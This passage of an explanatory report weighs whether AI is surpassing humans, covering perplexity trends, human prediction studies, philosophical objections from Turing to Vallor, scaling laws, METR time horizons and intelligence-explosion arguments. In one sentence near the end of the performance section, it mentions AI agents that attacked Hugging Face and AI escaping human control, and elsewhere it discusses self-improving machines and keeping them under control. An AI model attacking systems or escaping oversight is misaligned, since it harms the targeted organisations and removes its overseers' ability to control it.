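OpenAI's figures also seem to show progress speeding up sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If perplexity measures intelligence, the intelligence of OpenAI's models began to grow much faster at that point.

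The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the figures show this. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Ord also points out that the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Newer models train on more code than older ones, so they could improve on this text faster than on writing in general.

Another concern, which Mowshowitz mentions, is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text. Models from GPT-4o onwards use a larger vocabulary, which generally splits a text into fewer, longer tokens. If the penalties for a whole text add up to 1,000, the average is 0.91 over 1,100 tokens but 1.00 over 1,000 tokens, even though the prediction is equally good. Without a correction, the change could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look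 sharper than it was.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

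Capability indexes show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR researchers offered as a hypothesis on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use a longer answer, for example to reason through a problem, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mainly from that skill and its later progress from pretraining, the index could rise steadily throughout. An index has no natural unit, so a steady rise does not prove that intelligence grew steadily.

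Ivanov tried to separate the two kinds of progress by testing 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He measured them all on the same texts, adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's index score from its log-perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress came without any fall in perplexity (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he used code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's objection about code, at least for these models.

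Perplexity captures about half of the improvement across these 19 models. Ivanov concludes that if the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He isn't sure it does, and a company that had reached the limit would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

### The missing human score

All these figures compare models with other models. To find out how well people predict text, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, paid 60 people to guess each token in random passages from the web before seeing it. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same texts. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people who each spent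 about five hours making more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

Perplexity was harder to measure, because nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people two candidates at a time, the actual next token and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the right one. From 1,640 comparisons, they estimated the probabilities people would give to the actual tokens. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

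The estimate of human perplexity is rough because players could choose only 11 levels of probability, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at expressing uncertainty in numbers. People are also unfamiliar with tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words in the first game, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They still considered it very unlikely that even the best people could beat much larger models.

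GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, while the people it beat at predicting text could write coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate how likely each continuation is. Some continuations depend on obscure names and facts that no one person could remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that models may owe part of their advantage to this general knowledge, and adds that a good predictor can still be bad at planning.

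Machines surpassed people on this measure by 2019, long before they had any of the abilities that company leaders now cite. The game used web text, and programmers might do better on code they know well, but they would still have to beat models far stronger than GPT-2. Perplexity can help rank models because they all learn by predicting text. People don't learn mainly that way, so a person's score is a poor measure of their intelligence. The comparison is therefore an extreme case of poor construct validity.

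Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far AI gets ahead of people, and they favour perplexity as the measure. A limit at human-level perplexity would have ruled out GPT-2. To set a more useful limit, they would first have to use other tests to find out which abilities models have at each perplexity, and then compare those abilities with people's.

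## Whether high performance amounts to intelligence

GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text, but it was not generally considered more intelligent than them. Company leaders now point to much harder tests, but critics can still question whether doing well on any of them shows intelligence. Perhaps a machine could beat people at every test and still be no more intelligent than a pocket calculator. Philosophers were arguing about this long before machines could hold a conversation, and they disagree mainly about whether intelligence depends only on what a system does or also on how it does it.

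### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which from their typed answers. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what is now called the Turing test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person. Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, so a machine isn't penalised for having no body.

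The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of other people. In practice people assume that others think, and examiners find out whether a student understands something by asking questions about it. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this as a simple trick.

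Turing treated success in the imitation game as enough to settle whether a machine can think, but he did not treat failure as proof that it can't. A machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person. The game is also a poor test of whether AI has surpassed people, because a machine that performs too well is recognisable as a machine. Turing expected a successful machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

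### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against the idea that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a reader would say no, even though this isn't stated in the story, and the program could give the same answer.

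Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He recognises the characters only by their shapes and uses the rules to choose which ones to hand back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

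The argument assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either. According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the stories were about hamburgers. He adds that his opponents' only reason for believing that something in him understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and that the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

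He is right that good answers don't prove understanding. But his example of a person memorising the rules doesn't prove that understanding is absent, because part of a person can do something that the person can't. The visual system, for example, works out distances by calculations that the person could never do on paper. The example is also hard to imagine accurately. If a model performs a trillion operations for each word, a person who did one operation a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce a word. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand.

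Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room performs as well as a native speaker, but he could equally have assumed that it performs better. This matters for predictions about AI because, if the argument succeeds, a program could outperform people at every task without understanding anything. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine and allows that another machine with the same causal powers could also understand.

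### Block's table of answers

People are easy to fool, and the philosopher Ned Block gives an example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and replying with stock phrases. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But Block wanted an objection to equating performance with intelligence that would hold even with a perfect judge, so he described a machine that never gives a bad answer.

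Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the time are both limited. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers could write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer in advance.

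Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned his method would stop thinking him a genius. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. That process need not be human, and he would count Martians as intelligent if they did everything people do but had differently organised minds.

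The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could survive. It assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. It also assumes, very generously, that the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres.

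| Size of the store | Bits stored | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, estimated from its age | One per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | One per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| The Earth | One per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | One per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius | A trillion per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

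Even the first figure is too high, because signals from the far side of the store would arrive long after the test had ended. Allowing for the speed of light reduces it to about 27 seconds. Turing had in mind tests of about five minutes, which would require a table of roughly 10^1,505 entries.

Block had anticipated the point about size. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition, even one that is physically impossible. But conversation can be evidence of intelligence without defining it. Shieber (2006) argues that the Turing test remains valid if people accept statistical rather than logical proof. A system that talks sensibly for an hour is certainly not a lookup table, so it must work out at least some of its answers in another way.

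*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a measure by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of different responses a system can give by the number of bits needed to store the system. The score falls as a table grows, from about 0.0001 for 1,000 entries of 100 bits each to about 0.0000002 for a million such entries. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning also excludes the table, because it never learns.

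Language models memorise some of their training text, so a critic could still suspect that they are closer to Block's machine than they seem. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews what researchers have found by examining models' internal workings. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge and responds to descriptions of it in many languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed this activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes.

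Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding. They distinguish it from a grasp of facts about the world and from a grasp of the principles that connect those facts. As evidence that models can grasp principles, they describe networks that memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly begin to solve new ones. The network's internal complexity usually falls at that point, as if a rule had replaced the memorised answers. But they also report that models still use memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb alongside these better methods. A high score on one task therefore doesn't show which kind of process the model used on another.

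### Dreyfus on skill, body and situation

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its work on AI. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus wrote a pessimistic report concluding that the researchers were on completely the wrong track. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programs left out three things people do when they think: they are dimly aware of matters at the edge of their attention, they tell the essential from the accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity. He thought that progress on activities that need these abilities would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. His later book *What Computers Can't Do* has chapters on the body, on being in a situation and on human needs.

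Dreyfus assumed that nobody can write down everyday skill as a set of explicit rules, and that a computer can only follow explicit rules. The first assumption has held up well. Turing accepted a very similar view in 1950, when he agreed that no set of rules could cover what a person should do in every circumstance, even at traffic lights. But he distinguished rules that people consciously follow from laws of nature that describe their behaviour. A person or a machine could obey those laws without having any rules to follow consciously.

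This distinction applies to neural networks, which follow exact arithmetic although nobody writes the rules for each skill. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in an old Chinese story. His skill lies in the angle of his wrist and the pressure of his blade, and no list of rules could describe it completely. The paper argues that robots are now learning this kind of skill by trial and error and by imitation. Dreyfus was therefore right about the method most of his opponents used, but wrong to think that digital computers had no other.

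*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) defends a version of his view against the newer systems. It accepts that deep learning avoids the problems of relying on explicit rules, but argues that a model only calculates what is relevant, while a person cares about it. This is a real difference if models have no needs or concerns of their own. But it need not make them perform worse, because a model that reliably picks out the relevant facts will outperform a person who cares but misses them.

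Dreyfus's remarks about the body and situation are better supported. The Waymo taxi that tried to get around police cars made the kind of mistake he would have predicted. But engineers can train systems on such cases. *Transforming Agency* (2024) suggests that language models connected to robots might learn to cope skilfully with the physical world, which would bring AI much closer to the view of the mind that Dreyfus defended.

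### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn what language means from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. Intentions concern things outside language, such as windows, people and bank accounts. A system trained only on text has no access to these intentions, so it can't learn how expressions relate to them.

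In an example by Bender and Koller, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It does well at small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because this has worked before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and can't help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

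Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expect the lack of understanding to show in behaviour, at least in a sufficiently sensitive test. This makes their argument easier to check, but it applies to fewer systems than people often assume. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument alone predicts nothing about tasks done entirely in language, and justifies no strong prediction about models trained partly on images or other data. Bender and Koller accept the second limit. They mention that computer code often comes with tests that specify what a program should produce, and that a learner equipped to use these would have partial access to meaning. Today's models get such signals from reinforcement learning, and many also learn from pictures, so they are not in the position of the octopus.

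Other critics reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that their definition of understanding automatically excludes systems that deal only with text. Piantadosi (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argues that meaning doesn't depend on being able to pick out the thing a word refers to. For example, people understand "the first child born in the year 3000", although nobody can point to that child. By this standard, models have probably acquired some important aspects of meaning. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that researchers can map language models' representations of words onto vision models' representations of images, which suggests that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world.

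A mathematical version of the argument has more modest consequences. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, separate two sources of uncertainty about what a speaker means:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

- M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance and C is the context, which includes the surroundings and the earlier conversation.
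- H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the utterance.
- H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who also knows the context.
- I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes.

Suppose that a builder's shout of "Slab!" is equally likely to mean "bring me a slab" or "mind that slab", and that anyone on the building site can tell which is meant. The word alone leaves one bit of uncertainty, which the context removes. A listener who has only the word can't be right more than half the time, however much text they have studied. The theorem is about missing information, so it applies to a person who reads the word in a transcript as well as to a machine. A chatbot that has the earlier conversation has some of the context, and a robot with a camera on the site has more.

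### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects less to the machines than to how people describe them. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, her 2024 essay in the magazine *Noema*, she recalls questioning Yoshua Bengio at a conference in 2023. Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. Vallor asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, he interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?", and then asked why silicon couldn't perform any computation that a brain does.

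Bengio and Vallor were partly answering different questions. Bengio was discussing what a machine could do in principle, while Vallor was asking about existing systems. She doubts that the brain is some kind of biological computer but accepts that it might be. She also agrees with Bengio that AI is dangerous and needs much better regulation, but she came away thinking that their real disagreement was about people.

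"Superhuman", she writes, means "human, but more so". Nobody talks about superhuman cheetahs or aeroplanes, although both are faster than any runner. People call Superman superhuman because he loves, grieves, hopes and doubts more intensely than they do, and not just because he can fly, which a rocket can also do. Current AI, in her view, does none of this and is "dark inside". She concludes that anyone who calls it superhuman has reduced their idea of a human being to the performance of tasks.

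Vallor finds the same reduction in the companies' definitions. AGI used to mean a machine equivalent to a human mind, and IBM still describes it as having a self-aware consciousness. OpenAI's charter mentions only "economically valuable work", and Bengio's definition of superhuman AI mentions "a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks whether everything a person does is a task. She says that someone who treats playing with a child as a search for the most efficient solution is "doing it wrong". When she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of words, someone is likely to reply, seriously, that humans do the same. She fears that people will come to see themselves as slow and unreliable machines.

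Her book of the same year, *The AI Mirror*, develops this worry. A Stanford Social Innovation Review piece, also titled *The AI Mirror*, quotes her prediction that people will hear "again and again" that they are slower, weaker and less valuable than AI. According to Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, she also fears "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral and political reasoning to machines lose the practice they need to do it well.

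A company leader can reply that the claim is only about performance. Calling a chess program superhuman means that it beats every human player, and nobody takes this as an insult to the players or as a claim about the purpose of human life. Morris and colleagues called AlphaFold superhuman in the same sense, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness. A machine that outperforms people at research, persuasion and hacking would change the world whether or not it could grieve, and Bengio's warnings depend only on what such a machine could do.

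This reply answers the charge that the claim is false or confused, but only when speakers limit the claim to what systems can do, and some don't. "Smarter than all humans combined" sounds like a verdict on people as a whole, and few listeners will add "at the tasks we have tested". Vallor is also right that the choice of tasks is a judgement about what matters. A threshold based on paid work ignores most of what parents, friends and citizens do. Bostrom's 1998 definition is less open to this criticism because it includes wisdom and social skills, but it is much harder to test.

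Definitions based on performance don't fit some activities. A machine might keep a child amused for longer than a parent could, but it wouldn't have done the same thing better, because part of the point of a parent playing with a child is that the parent wants to be there. If "virtually all domains" includes such activities, performance alone can't establish that AI has surpassed people in them.

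The weakest part of Vallor's case is her certainty about what AI lacks. She may well be right that current systems feel nothing, but she offers no test for it. She also describes them as only calculating paths and returning symbols. We can infer little from this about whether they understand anything, since a comparable description of the brain would mention only cells and electrical signals. Her prediction about how people will come to see themselves doesn't depend on these claims, but her evidence for it so far is mostly what she has heard in lectures and online.

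### What the mathematical results change

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the old objection that computers cannot produce anything new. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that philosophers and mathematicians wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. When an Anthropic model, with no human input, found the method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it produced something no programmer had thought of.

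The result also can't have come from a lookup table like Block's. All the intelligence in his machine belongs to the people who filled in the table, and they couldn't have entered an answer that nobody knew. The model also had no expert's answer to copy, as a chess player might copy a grandmaster's moves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) had already called the lookup-table view highly implausible in the cases it examined. The model may still have combined known techniques, as mathematicians also do.

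Proofs found by AI also weaken Dreyfus's argument somewhat. In 1965 he cited AI's failure to prove any interesting theorems as a sign of trouble for the field, and finding a long proof requires exactly the ability to tell what is essential from what isn't. But mathematics involves the body less than almost anything else people do, so a proof is no evidence of skill in a kitchen or on a crowded street.

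The results hardly affect Bender and Koller's argument. A computer can check a proof in Lean by applying rules to symbols without knowing what they stand for, so mathematics is one of the areas where text alone should take a system furthest. Searle's argument also survives, because he assumed excellent answers from the start. The results count more against Vallor's image of AI as a mirror. She compares relying on it in a new crisis to climbing an unfamiliar mountain while looking in a mirror that points backwards, but in mathematics, models trained on past work have now gone beyond that work. Her comparison may still hold for moral and political problems, which have no proof checker.

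### Performance, understanding and consciousness

Much of this dispute comes from using "intelligence" to mean performance, understanding or consciousness. A system performs better than people if it gets better results at stated tasks. It understands a subject if it grasps how the parts are connected, so that it can explain its answers and deal with new cases. It is conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Block explicitly used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. The leaders' claim compares AI with people, and they support it mainly with evidence about performance.

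People can test performance directly, but understanding is harder to test because a system may have memorised the answers or found a shortcut. New problems, follow-up questions and examination of a model's internal workings all provide evidence. By these standards, current models understand some things, though less evenly than a person who gave equally good answers would. Critics who believe understanding must include experience will reject this conclusion, and by their definition no benchmark could show that a machine thinks. Vallor takes this position, and Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* quotes her comparing thought without experience to "water without the hydrogen".

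Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. A language model's statements about its own consciousness are poor evidence, because it has learned from billions of sentences in which people describe their feelings. Turing admitted that consciousness was a mystery but didn't think anyone had to solve it to find out how well a machine could answer questions.

If the leaders are right, the consequences depend on the differences between performance, understanding and consciousness. A machine needs only to outperform people to take their jobs or escape their control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need feelings to do so. Understanding matters to anyone who relies on AI in situations its developers never tested, such as a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit no known disease. Consciousness matters to whether people could wrong a machine by switching it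 off, and even a perfect benchmark score is very little help in deciding that.

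## The reasons given for expecting machines to pass humans

Company leaders expect AI to outperform people mainly because it has improved steadily for years and now helps to build its successors. Some critics doubt that either process will continue long enough, and others think that today's methods can't reach human level at all.

### Scaling laws

The first reason rests partly on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), whose authors mostly worked at OpenAI. Three of them, Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, are now leaders of Anthropic. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that pretraining loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the computing power used for training:

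L ∝ C^(−0.05)

- L is the pretraining loss.
- C is the amount of computation, provided that the developer divides it efficiently between a larger model and more text.
- ∝ means "is proportional to".

Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The discovery helped justify enormous investments, because a company could train a few cheap models and estimate how well an expensive one would predict text before paying for it.

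By the same formula, halving the loss would take 2^20 times as much computation, or about a million times. Altman accepted a similar relationship in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If he is right, steady progress requires budgets that keep multiplying, or better algorithms that have the same effect. A scaling law also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, so it can't be used to predict when AI will pass people.

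### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is closer to what the leaders are claiming, because it compares models with skilled people on whole tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has this form:

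p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- p(t) is the predicted probability that the model succeeds.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p(t) is one half.
- β (beta) determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

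METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times in this table, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column starts from Claude Mythos Preview's sixteen-hour time horizon in April 2026 and assumes a 2,000-hour working year.

| Models included in the trend | Horizon doubles every | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | About January 2030 |
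| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | About October 2028 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About December 2027 |

The choice of starting year changes the answer by two years. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. This speed-up came from a new training method, and nobody can tell from the curve when that method will stop producing gains or whether another will replace it.

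The measurements are also less exact than they appear on the chart. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 66 of the 170 original tasks were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less. It argues that METR should have given the most prominence to its results on more realistic tasks.

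METR warns against reading too much into the trend. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The human times measure how long a newcomer to the project would take, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for another kind of work is 1,000 times shorter but doubles at the same rate, it is only about ten doublings behind, or three and a half years at 131 days each. A slower rate would make the delay much longer.

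METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

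Records of actual work inside the companies show a wider gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how the company's own researchers use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, working without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model.

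In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these records, and similar ones from Google, with what METR's trend would predict. He puts the predicted horizon at 80% reliability at 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for its own work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trend. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a capability index, not from METR's tests, and part of the gap comes from comparing the best model overall with OpenAI's. When he matched the models, the ratio fell to 33. Researchers may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, whereas people have completed most of METR's.

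Even a ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take less than two years at the recent rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, extrapolating from METR's chart will give dates far too early for ordinary research work. The trend is good evidence that AI will soon surpass skilled people at long programming tasks with a clear test of success, but much weaker evidence about work without one.

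### The intelligence explosion

Extrapolation assumes that whatever caused past progress will continue. The second reason, self-improvement, is that machines will speed up progress by designing better machines. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it told them how to keep it under control.

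Good did not explain why the improvements would continue or how large they would be. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

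1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers also allowed "before long" to mean centuries and "soon after" to mean decades, so the argument doesn't support a date such as 2030.

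Premise 2 depends on people creating AI by a method they can extend. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't keep improving the method to have ever cleverer children. Developers can extend deep learning by adding more computation, more data and better algorithms, so the premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

Premise 3 is harder to defend. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, under which any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers recognised such diminishing returns as a possible obstacle. The calculation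 also assumes that intelligence can be measured in percentages, but nobody has found a unit for it.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion have given far too little evidence for their extraordinary claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The machines' intelligence would have to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and few processes grow that way.

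Thorstad's first specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, better machines will face harder problems, and their extra intelligence may be only enough to keep progress steady.

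Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how fast the difficulty rises. If each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research AI can do, progress accelerates when the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down when it takes more. The number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over the roughly 21 doublings in the period that Bloom's team studied, so each doubling took, on average, only about 14% more researchers than the one before. By this test, the chip industry's diminishing returns would not have been steep enough to stop an explosion.

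However, a chip with twice as many transistors can't do twice as much research. Thorstad separately objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting. The scaling law for language models is even starker, with a million times as much computation only halving the loss. Optimists can answer that small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability, but that answer depends on how one measures ability.

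Thorstad also argues that progress requires several things at once and is limited by the slowest. AI can write code faster, but experiments still need chips, electricity and time. Suppose research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding takes half of a researcher's day. If AI makes coding instantaneous, the researcher becomes twice as productive, and better coding tools can't increase that further.

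People can get around some bottlenecks by doing more of the work that has become easier. A July note by METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, to estimate how much Anthropic's researchers' total output rose when they were producing eight times as much code. The formula allows extra code to replace some of the other work. If coding used to take half of their time, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as useful, line for line, as the old.

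These objections matter less to the leaders' claim than to Good's. AI could surpass people in every field through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion, and it would not need to become orders of magnitude more intelligent to do so. Thorstad's arguments count mainly against predictions of a sudden jump and against forecasts of near dates that depend on one.

### Self-improvement in 2026

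AI companies now have some data on self-improvement, which philosophers had lacked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced in September 2026 that the company had built an automated "research intern". The system can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to speed up less than the output of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks, and people still choose its research priorities.

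The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

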